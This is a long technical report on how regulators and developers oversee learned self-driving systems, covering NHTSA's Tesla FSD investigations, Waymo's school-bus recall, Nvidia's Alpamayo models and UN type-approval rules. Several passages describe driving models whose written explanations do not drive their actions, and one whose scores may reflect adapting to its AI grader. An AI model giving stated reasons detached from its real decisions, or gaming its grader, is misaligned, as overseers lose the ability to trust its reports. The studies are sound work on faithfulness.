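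The arrows are useful for oversight because a driver can see a wrong turn coming and intervene. techAU's reviewer says the hardest part of supervising FSD is working out what the car is about to do. On the old display, a missing van was a crude but valuable warning that the software had not detected it. The realistic generated video is harder to assess because it can look complete even if the network ignores a van when it steers, and it could fill a gap with plausible traffic. Tesla would have to test how closely the video matches the driving, for example by checking whether vans that the car fails to brake for are also missing from the video.

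### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and can require recalls. Its longest-running investigation of FSD concerns fog, airborne dust and glare. The first evidence came from four crash reports, which manufacturers must file under a standing order, rather than from owner complaints.

| Date | Step |
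|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD is involved in a fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports this crash, and begins work on a software update the next day |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million cars |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
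| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of them to 23 September |

When Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises nine crashes. In those that the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. In the additional crashes that Tesla's answers revealed, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

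Tesla did its own analysis of whether its update would have helped in the nine crashes. NHTSA writes that the update "may have affected" three of them. *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (Associated Press, 2026) instead reports Tesla as saying that three of the crashes would not have happened. Neither account claims that the update would have helped in the other six. In April 2025, Tesla had also announced direct photon counting, a technique it said eliminated the effect of glare. Eleven months later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

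The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for much of what an investigator would want from a learned system:

- For each crash: video, vehicle logs, a recreation of what the driver's screen showed, and a rendering of the planned path with the relevant road users
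- For each software change: the reason for it, and the expected and actual reduction in crashes
- For two trained warning functions: the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and counts of correct and incorrect detections

The names of the two warning functions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, suggest that Tesla has separate checks for poor visibility alongside the driving network. Both have cut-off values that can be inspected and changed like a threshold in an arbitration graph, but changing one has side effects. Suppose a function detects 60 of 100 dangerous fog banks and raises 50 false alarms. With a lower cut-off, it might detect 90 but raise 500 false alarms, and drivers would start to ignore the warnings. NHTSA asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking made the system miss more real hazards.

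NHTSA also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The public cannot read that document. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation are either fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction.

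The extension is the latest published step. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) lists the requests Tesla needed more time to answer, including those for crash records and all relevant software changes. Tesla said it needed six more weeks to identify the changes and compile the supporting information. More than two years after Tesla began its update, NHTSA has not published a finding on whether the update works.

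### A closed case and a Maryland intersection

NHTSA has finished investigating a smaller Tesla feature, Smart Summon, which lets owners move a car remotely. Tesla responded to the reported collisions with six software updates. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), these were meant to help the cars detect obstacles and blocked cameras and react to moving objects such as gates. The sixth update added detections from a separate neural network, so Tesla corrected the fault partly by adding a component. Electrek reports that NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, and that the agency said this was not a finding that no defect exists. NHTSA judged the updates by their results on the road and did not certify the network.

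Owners' complaints play a larger part in another investigation, into FSD running red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic. It began in October 2025 with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured. Several incidents had occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) notes that Tesla had since taken action there, but does not describe it. Correcting an error in Tesla's map data would not have changed how FSD handled similar traffic lights at other intersections, whereas retraining the network might have made it better or worse there too.

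Some of the cars had stopped completely at a red light and then driven on. The network might have mistaken the light for green, reacted to a signal for another lane, or recognised the red light and gone anyway. To separate these explanations, NHTSA asks in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should show how the system classified the signals and whether it did so correctly, what manoeuvre and target lane it planned, and what it told the driver. NHTSA also asks about any conflicts between the system's displays and its planned actions.

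By then, the agency had received 62 complaints. Tesla's answers on its tests and software changes were due in January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved that deadline to 13 April. If Tesla's system had used an arbitration graph, NHTSA would still have had to ask what the perception system had output, but the planned manoeuvre would have had a name, and a red light would have appeared as a stop line in one of the graph's conditions.

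### Does fixing one fault cause another?

The mathematics of training supports Orzechowski's warning that correcting a learned system in one situation may change its behaviour in others. Suppose developers retrain a network on situation A, in which fog half hides an obstacle. One step changes the parameters by −η · ∇L_A. The error in some other situation B then changes by approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η · (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

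If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the network improves in both situations, but if they point in opposite directions, it becomes worse in B. For example, if B is harmless steam rising from a manhole cover, a network that learns to brake earlier for vague grey shapes in fog may also brake for the steam.

Developers can guard against this by training on both situations together. The change in B is then

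ΔL_B ≈ −η · (∇L_A · ∇L_B + |∇L_B|²)

The added term always lowers the error in B, and with enough examples the network may learn to tell fog from steam. This protects the situations that developers include but does nothing specific for a situation C that nobody has thought of.

FlowDrive's results are consistent with this. One change to its training data lowered its overall score and another raised it, so retraining can do more good than harm.

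NHTSA writes that Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. In software development, a regression is something that worked before a change and no longer does, so Tesla evidently expects some updates to make the system worse. The agency asks how Tesla defines and calculates the measure, and whether the definition has changed. Without that information, a report of few regressions could reflect either a careful update or a narrow definition.

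Changes to hand-written software can also have side effects, as Junior's merging thresholds did. A car with the Karlsruhe graph would never park if a developer moved Parking below Urban Driving. But when a developer swaps two neighbouring options in a priority list, the choice in a given cycle can change only if both are applicable and nothing above them is. A new threshold for a gap matters only where the gap lies between the old value and the new one. Testers can search recorded drives for these moments. They have no such condition to narrow the search when a network is retrained, so they have to test as widely as they can.

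Orzechowski's argument is therefore more convincing about how much work it takes to check a correction than about whether a network will drive worse. A team with enough recordings may catch more side effects in a network than a small team catches in its graph.

Some corrections to FSD don't require retraining. Version 15 can slow down for speed cameras, and if the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car stores the location and no longer slows down there. The effect is clear and limited to that location, though a safety regulator might object to it.

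### What a large fleet can detect

Tesla has more driving data to test against than any university. Merritt reports Elluswamy as saying that Tesla's cars can supply 500 years of driving data every day, and that software triggers pick out rare situations. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) describes neural simulation as central to Tesla's approach. In neural simulation, one network generates the scenes in which the driving network is tested. Developers can see what would have happened if a new version had braked earlier, which a fixed recording cannot show. However, a simulator trained on few examples of dense fog may produce unrealistic fog.

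Fleet data can reveal a general deterioration fairly quickly. In October 2026, Tesla reported one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged. If each of two versions has n collisions over the same distance, the ratio of their rates has a relative uncertainty of about √(2/n). To distinguish a difference of 10% from chance at twice this uncertainty,

2 · √(2/n) = 0.1, so n = 800

collisions per version. At Tesla's rate, that takes 4.8 billion miles. In a post quoted by NHTSA, Tesla wrote that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. If FSD drove all of them, 23 days would be enough. It drives only some of them, so the comparison would take longer, but a manufacturer of this size can make it.

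Total collisions can still fall when an update introduces a new fault. Suppose an update reduces collisions at junctions from 100 to 50 but increases collisions in fog from 5 to 20. The total falls by a third, from 105 to 70. Developers would notice the increase in collisions in fog only if they counted them separately.

Tesla advertises "25x better handling of safety critical cases" for version 15 and attributes it to a lower rate of critical interventions, but it has not defined a critical intervention or named the baseline. If the claim referred to major collisions, the new rate would be about one per 150 million miles. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, Tesla would need roughly 450 million miles without a major collision. Before the release, version 15 had been running for months in Tesla's robotaxis, of which NHTSA estimates there are about 1,000, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers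 Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*. If each drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would take about six years to cover that distance. The figure must therefore depend on more frequent events, and somebody has to judge which of those are critical.

Comparisons with human drivers have a similar problem. Tesla says that FSD is nine times safer than the average US driver, who has a major collision every 660,000 miles. Teslas driven manually with active safety features have one every 2.0 million miles, which reduces FSD's advantage to a factor of three. Even that figure describes FSD and a supervising driver together. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) calls the company's statistics misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation.

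Fleet testing also depends on a complete record of failures, because a crash in fog that nobody has labelled as such cannot become a test case for the next version. During the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes some crashes may be missing from the count as a result.

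## Nvidia and Waymo: learned driving with stated reasons and separate checks

To find out why a Tesla ran a red light, NHTSA has to ask the company what the network detected and planned. Some developers try to make such questions easier to answer by training the driving network to output an explanation for its decisions. The Alpamayo models from the chip maker Nvidia, for example, produce a short written explanation with each trajectory. Another approach is to have separate software check the learned model's trajectory before the car follows it, as Nvidia does in the system it supplies to Mercedes-Benz and Waymo does in its robotaxis.

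### A reason and a trajectory

Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images, writes text and outputs an action. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes three steps, which together take 99 milliseconds:

1. An encoder converts the images from several cameras into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The car's recent motion becomes tokens too.
2. Cosmos-Reason, a model that Nvidia trained for robots and vehicles, writes the explanation and then a rough trajectory in tokens.
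3. A decoder turns this into 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. Like FlowDrive, it starts from random noise and follows a learned direction.

If o stands for the images and recent motion, z for the text and a for the trajectory, the model's output has the probability

p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o)

The last factor lets the trajectory depend on both the text and o, so the network can learn to plan from the images without using the text.

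### Where the reasons come from

Recordings of human driving do not explain the driver's decisions, so Nvidia had to add explanations. It used automatic labelling and human annotators to build a dataset called Chain of Causation, in which each explanation links a concrete driving decision to something the car could observe. Nvidia criticises earlier datasets for vague advice, such as to be cautious, and for superficial causes, such as sunny weather. Some annotators of those datasets had watched the whole clip and cited events that happened after the driver acted, and a network trained on such explanations learns to cite causes that are not in its input.

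Even careful labels are guesses about the driver's motives. An annotator may write that a driver slowed down for a pedestrian at a crossing, when the driver was actually reacting to a speed camera beyond it. The network therefore learns to give the reason a sensible observer would give.

After this stage, Nvidia applies reinforcement learning with three aims. In simplified form, the reward is

R = w₁ · Q + w₂ · C + w₃ · T

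where Q is a grade that a large reasoning model gives the text, C measures whether the text and the trajectory agree, T is the quality of the trajectory, and the w's are weights. If the text announces that the car will slow down and the trajectory speeds up, C is low.

C can be high even if the text did not influence the trajectory. If the network works out from the images that it should slow down and uses this result for both outputs, the two agree perfectly, although deleting the text would not change the trajectory. The text may also give the wrong cause for the right manoeuvre. If it says that the car is slowing down for a pedestrian when the car is actually slowing down for the vehicle ahead, the car still does what the text announced.

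### The reported gains

Nvidia compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that outputs only a trajectory, with no reasoning. Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. These figures are relative, so a fall from four close encounters per hundred drives to three would be a 25% reduction.

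The comparison is good evidence that reasoning data improves driving, but it doesn't show how. Learning to name the pedestrian may have given the network better internal features during training, in which case it would drive just as well on the road without generating any text.

Reinforcement learning raised the quality of the reasoning by 45% and its agreement with the action by 37%. The quality scores came from a large reasoning model, and a model of this kind had also supplied the feedback in training, so some of the 45% may reflect the network adapting to its grader. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), however, finds a tension between reasoning and driving when a leading driving model is trained with reinforcement learning. It therefore proposes making faithfulness, meaning that the text reflects the model's actual decision, an explicit goal of training.

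### Editing the reasons

The direct way to test whether a stated reason affects a car's path is to change the reason and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its explanation, edited the text, fed it back with the same images, and measured how far the new trajectory was from the original.

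A network can react to any change in wording, even a meaningless one. The researchers therefore also fed in a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

where d is the average distance in metres between matching points of the two trajectories. The table gives the results for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events. The last row shows how far the trajectory moved when the model received no camera images.

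| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Negate the decision | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Rewrite the decision, for example from right to left | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's output changed more when its text was missing than when the text was wrong, so the model seems to need some text but to depend little on what the text means. By contrast, a false reason moved the trajectory of Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to R1, by about 0.6 metres, while deleting the reason had no more effect than rewording it. The text can therefore change Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory, but in normal driving the car would take nearly the same path without it.

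Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the most effective change of meaning, the rewritten decision in Alpamayo-1.5, moved the trajectory only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That comparison is debatable because the averages mix decisions that call for very different shifts. If a car moves half a metre to one side to pass a truck, the opposite decision puts it at most one metre away, so a shift of 0.6 metres would be large. If the choice is between driving on at 10 metres per second and remaining stationary, the two paths are 30 metres apart on average over six seconds, and a shift of 0.6 metres would be almost nothing.

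### Left, right and the removed truck

In another test, which required no editing, the researchers took the scenes in which a model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right and checked whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 66 of 74 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance.

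The test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models, whose texts often describe small sideways moves within a lane. On a left-hand bend, a car that keeps slightly to the right still ends up to the left of where it was pointing. A car that has passed a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the trajectory. The researchers would have to measure sideways movement relative to the lane to rule this out.

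AutoVLA's results show most clearly that a model's text can agree with its driving but have little influence on it. The text predicts the car's direction about nine times out of ten, yet false text hardly changes that direction. Such text could help a passenger anticipate the car's next move, but an investigator could not rely on it to explain a crash.

The researchers also removed objects from the camera images, using an editing tool that erases shadows and reflections as well. This addresses the main weakness of such tests on end-to-end policies. When they removed the object named in an explanation, the models' new explanations no longer included it, but the planned trajectory did not always change. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation was first that it would move right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, the explanation was that it would move left because of another vehicle,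 yet the planned path was nearly the same.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) goes further and calls the written reasoning ornamental. Its experiments inserted texts that prescribed emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5 in any configuration, although this model was the most sensitive to the text's meaning in the tests by Manalu and colleagues. The two studies may differ in how they fed the text in. Manalu and colleagues edited the model's own sentence, and checked their procedure by feeding the unedited sentence back through the same route. The size of the effect in this model remains uncertain until somebody runs both procedures side by side.

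Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not gone through reinforcement learning, so its results do not show how well the reward for agreement works. Alpamayo-1.5 had gone through reinforcement learning, but it matched its stated direction no more often than Alpamayo-R1 did.

Manalu and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Song's team found that planning could remain strong without it and suggested that the reasoning is a by-product of planning.

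Some newer models may have no written reasoning to edit. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that developers are moving the reasoning into the network's hidden states because generating long texts is too slow for real-time driving. It calls for tests that intervene on the reasoning, since a faster model may keep the improvement in driving but lose the connection between its reasoning and its actions.

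### How an arbitration log differs

Suppose the car stays behind the slow delivery van from the earlier example. Alpamayo might generate the explanation that the car is keeping its lane because another car is approaching on the left. The log of an arbitration graph might show that Change Lane was inapplicable because the 9-metre gap was below the 14-metre minimum.

The software compared those two numbers when it made the choice. Anyone can replace the 9 with a 15 and rerun the condition to see whether Change Lane becomes applicable, so no study is needed to establish whether the log is faithful. The log cannot contain a plausible reason that played no part in the selection, but it can be incomplete, for example if it omits a hysteresis margin, and the 9 metres may be a perception error.

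Alpamayo's text can mention things that an arbitration graph has no condition for, such as an unusual load sticking out of a truck. This makes the text useful for searching recorded drives. A developer could collect every scene in which the text mentions a pedestrian but the car did not slow down, then examine those scenes by other means.

### Nvidia's paired stacks

Nvidia presented DRIVE AV, the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, at the CES trade fair in January 2026. An end-to-end model does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and sets limits. DRIVE AV is a driver-assistance system, so a person still has to supervise it.

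It is unclear whether this car generates explanations. Constellation Research (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the Mercedes would go on the road with Alpamayo. But Constellation Research also describes the published model, Alpamayo 1, as a tool for researchers, and Nvidia's announcement of the Mercedes software does not mention Alpamayo.

Nvidia has published several brief descriptions of how the two stacks fit together. A diagram in the product brief for Halos, its safety system, shows a modular stack with perception, prediction and planning beside an end-to-end model (Nvidia, 2025). After a stage labelled "Safety Guardrails", the controller receives either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. As in the Simplex architecture and a priority arbitrator with a verifier, the car uses the fallback plan only if the learned plan fails validation.

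Sarah Tariq, who leads Nvidia's driving software, described something closer to a cost arbitrator. The car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). Huang's list of components includes a "policy and safety evaluator", which would fit either description.

The difference can change what the car does behind the delivery van. Suppose the learned model proposes overtaking with a gap slightly above the minimum, while the classical stack proposes staying behind. If the diagram is correct, the car overtakes because the plan is valid. If Tariq's description is correct, the software compares the two plans and the car may stay behind. Predicting the car's behaviour therefore requires knowing which account is correct and, if it is Tariq's, how the software weighs safety against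 comfort.

In a 2026 post about robotaxis, Nvidia describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that behave within defined bounds. They include driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Such rules could be as readable as the conditions of an arbitration graph, but Nvidia has not published the thresholds or how often the rules reject the learned plan.

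The design has one clear advantage over the Karlsruhe graph, whose components and verifiers all share one environment model. Nvidia's diagram shows the modular stack with its own perception, and the company says in a post on the car's safety rating that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. The modular stack might therefore detect a pedestrian that the end-to-end model missed. But both stacks start from sensor data, so camera glare from a low sun could affect both.

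### Waymo's readable layer

Waymo trains its driving model end to end but keeps some intermediate results in readable form. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two encoders. One combines camera, laser and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model, based on Google's Gemini, for rare situations that require more interpretation. For example, the vision-language model can signal that the car should take another route if a vehicle is on fire beside an otherwise clear lane.

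Both encoders pass their results to a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. The parts exchange learned features, which are lists of numbers that people can't interpret, so training can adjust the whole chain. The model also produces a list of objects with their attributes and a map of the road. Waymo's design avoids the problem of the missing field for hazard lights, but the object list may not contain everything that influenced the trajectory.

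A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also shows written rationales among the outputs of Waymo's model. Waymo has not published whether the rationales affect the driving, so they raise the same question as Alpamayo's texts.

A separate onboard layer then checks the learned model's trajectories. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, has argued that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best AI models hallucinate, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo calls the validation rigorous but has not disclosed what the layer checks, whether it uses rules or trained networks, or what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory.

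| | Mosaic | Nvidia's DRIVE AV | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of trajectories | A largely learned planner and a rule-based one | An end-to-end model and a modular stack | A learned model |
| Check | A collision forecast for two seconds | Rule-based guardrails, details unpublished | A validation layer, details unpublished |
| After a rejection | The other planner, then emergency braking | A fallback plan | Unpublished |
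| Perception | Perfect, from the benchmark | Apparently separate for each stack | Largely shared |

The entry on Waymo's perception follows from Waymo's own description, in which the decoder that generates the trajectory also supplies signals for validating it. The readable objects come from the same model. If that model misses a cyclist, the validation layer may miss the cyclist too, unless it receives separate sensor data.

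Waymo corrects the learned model using another trained system, the Critic, which searches recorded drives for poor behaviour. The company then generates better alternatives, trains the model on them and tests the result in simulation before releasing it. The method resembles Tesla's use of fleet data, and its corrections can have the same kind of side effects.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin.

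| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The period begins in which Atlanta's schools report six incidents |
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys a software release dated 20 August |
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October 2025 | A Waymo committee decides on an urgent software update |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the update on all affected cars |
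| Early December 2025 | Waymo and the Austin school district test cars with real buses |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually specific cause for cars driving on after stopping for a school bus. The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a stopped car sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

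This kind of fault would be familiar to someone who works with arbitration graphs, and readable intermediate results do not prevent it. Two behaviours were applicable, staying put for the bus and clearing the way, and the software chose the wrong one. Nobody had changed either behaviour, but a new prediction method made the condition for clearing the way true in situations where it had previously been false. Similarly, shortening the corridor for Follow Lane would change when the Karlsruhe car changes lanes.

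Waymo's monitoring had recorded the 22 September event, the first that the company attributes to this fault. In October, its engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. With the remedy, the car no longer prioritises clearing the way over remaining stationary for the bus. This is safer than only correcting the predictions, because the car should stay stationary even if a prediction is wrong again. Taken literally, the new priority also means that the car would not move for an ambulance behind it while the bus was loading. The recall report does not state whether Waymo wrote the new priority as a rule or trained the model to follow it.

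The case also suggests that the validation layer can miss a traffic violation. A trajectory past a stopped bus may be free of collisions, and Waymo stresses in the report that the car's ability to detect and avoid people still worked fully. A collision check would therefore have accepted the trajectory, just as Orzechowski's verifiers could accept driving through a red light at an empty junction. Either Waymo's layer did not check the traffic rule on stopped buses, or it relied on the same mistaken judgement.

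### Testing the remedy

The Austin Independent School District (2025) wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five had occurred after Waymo reassured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours, and Waymo refused.

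Those five violations are weak evidence that the remedy failed, since Waymo was still installing it car by car until 17 November. The test in December was meant to settle whether it worked. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. After the test, Waymo cars committed two or three more violations on the road.

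A test of this size can easily miss a rare fault. If a car drives past one stopped bus in 100, the chance that it passes none in 100 staged encounters is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and it would take about 300 encounters without a failure to reduce that chance to 5%. A car park also lacks the traffic that led the software to misjudge the situation.

By mid-January 2026, the district's count had risen to 24. The five new violations came over eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week, less than half the earlier rate. But if three of those weeks were holidays, the rate was one per school week, and with so few violations the decline could be due to chance.

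At least one later incident, on 12 January, was caused instead by the remote agent's wrong answer about the bus's signals. The new priority could not have helped, because the car would have had to recognise the signals itself or reject the agent's answer. According to the NTSB, five other vehicles also passed that bus.

NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. The problem therefore continued, but the remedy may still have had some effect, because vehicles had driven with the fault Waymo described for only about two months, and the period after the remedy may have been several times longer. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according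 to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### What outsiders could learn

Much of the public evidence came from bus cameras that Waymo does not control, and a district without them might have noticed very little. The Austin district had fitted all 519 of its buses with cameras in 2024 to catch human drivers, who still pass the buses illegally about 7,000 times a year.

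Waymo's short account is the only public source on the cause of the original fault, and it contains no log, threshold or recorded prediction. The account also does not fit every incident. Waymo writes that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) dates the Atlanta incidents from May. In Austin, the school district's transport director said some cars had not stopped at all, whereas the recall concerns cars that were stopping or had stopped. These incidents may have had other causes that Waymo has not published.

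Outsiders also cannot calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and nobody has published how often the cars stopped correctly. With an arbitration log, an investigator could search every drive for cycles in which another behaviour took over while the car was waiting for a bus. Waymo may be able to run a similar search on its records, but the public would depend on the company or NHTSA to release the result.

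Another recall, in June 2026, involved motorway construction zones. Waymo (2026) attributes the events to the software giving the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted its cars' motorway driving while its engineers looked for the causes.

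## Type approval: what regulators ask of a driving system

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, lights and airbags but not how software chooses a manoeuvre. NHTSA's investigations and recalls come only once vehicles are on the road. Waymo's cars, for example, were already carrying passengers when NHTSA began to ask how they behaved around school buses.

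In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer first needs type approval, an authority's decision that a vehicle type or system meets the rules. European authorities also test updates before release and can refuse them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. The authorities therefore have to judge how a system will behave in situations it has not yet met.

### The rules in December 2026

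| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Systems that do all the driving, at least under some conditions | Not yet in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same systems, under an agreement that includes the United States | Established, but each country decides how to adopt it |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance under constant supervision | In force |
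| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force |
| US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards | Vehicle equipment and crash protection | In force |

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It covers both driverless cars and cars that drive themselves in certain situations and then hand control back to a person.

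The global technical regulation does not bind US manufacturers by itself. Each signatory should start a national process to adopt all or part of it, or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulators' working papers, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. China has published a mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

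A car that needs constant supervision falls under Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist drivers "who always remain responsible for vehicle control" (EUR-Lex). Tesla's supervised system and Waymo's robotaxis therefore face different rules, even though both rely on learned driving.

### What a manufacturer has to deliver

Regulation 185 contains few tests with a fixed pass mark. Japan's representative told the forum that it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and reports from the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). For a lane change, the manufacturer's file might include the following:

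| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Audited safety management system | Rules on who may change a minimum gap and which tests have to follow |
| Safety case | The claim that lane changes are safe, with arguments and evidence |
| Tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation | Lane changes with a fast car approaching from behind, and proof that the simulator is realistic enough |
| Data storage | A record of whether the system was driving at the time of a crash |
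| Monitoring and reporting in service | Reports of dangerous lane changes after approval |

The file is organised around the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An authority that doubts a claim can ask for a demonstration, an audit or more tests.

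The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, defines such a driver with a model who takes 0.4 seconds to notice a car cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. A manufacturer could also use crash statistics, which can give a different answer. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers choose and explain their own approach, and no approach counts as better in principle. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, so the first applicants could have to justify their benchmark as well as their results.

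British officials have pointed out that Regulation 185 contains some requirements without instructions for assessing them. They have also examined whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. Separate approval would suit a company such as Nvidia and avoid repeated assessments, but the carmaker might not receive all the information it needs.

The EU's own 2022 regulation requires similar evidence. Its recitals, published on EUR-Lex, cover safety management, traffic scenarios, validation and data from vehicles in use. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, approvals under the regulation were at first limited to small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year.

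### No duty to be readable

Regulation 185 is technology-neutral and based on performance, according to Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, so an arbitration graph and an end-to-end policy can both qualify, and manufacturers don't have to use a decision process that people can read. If the recorder resembles the one in Regulation 157, it has to log events such as activation, a request to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre, but not the reasons for them. An investigator could then learn that the car swerved under its own control, but not which gap it had measured.

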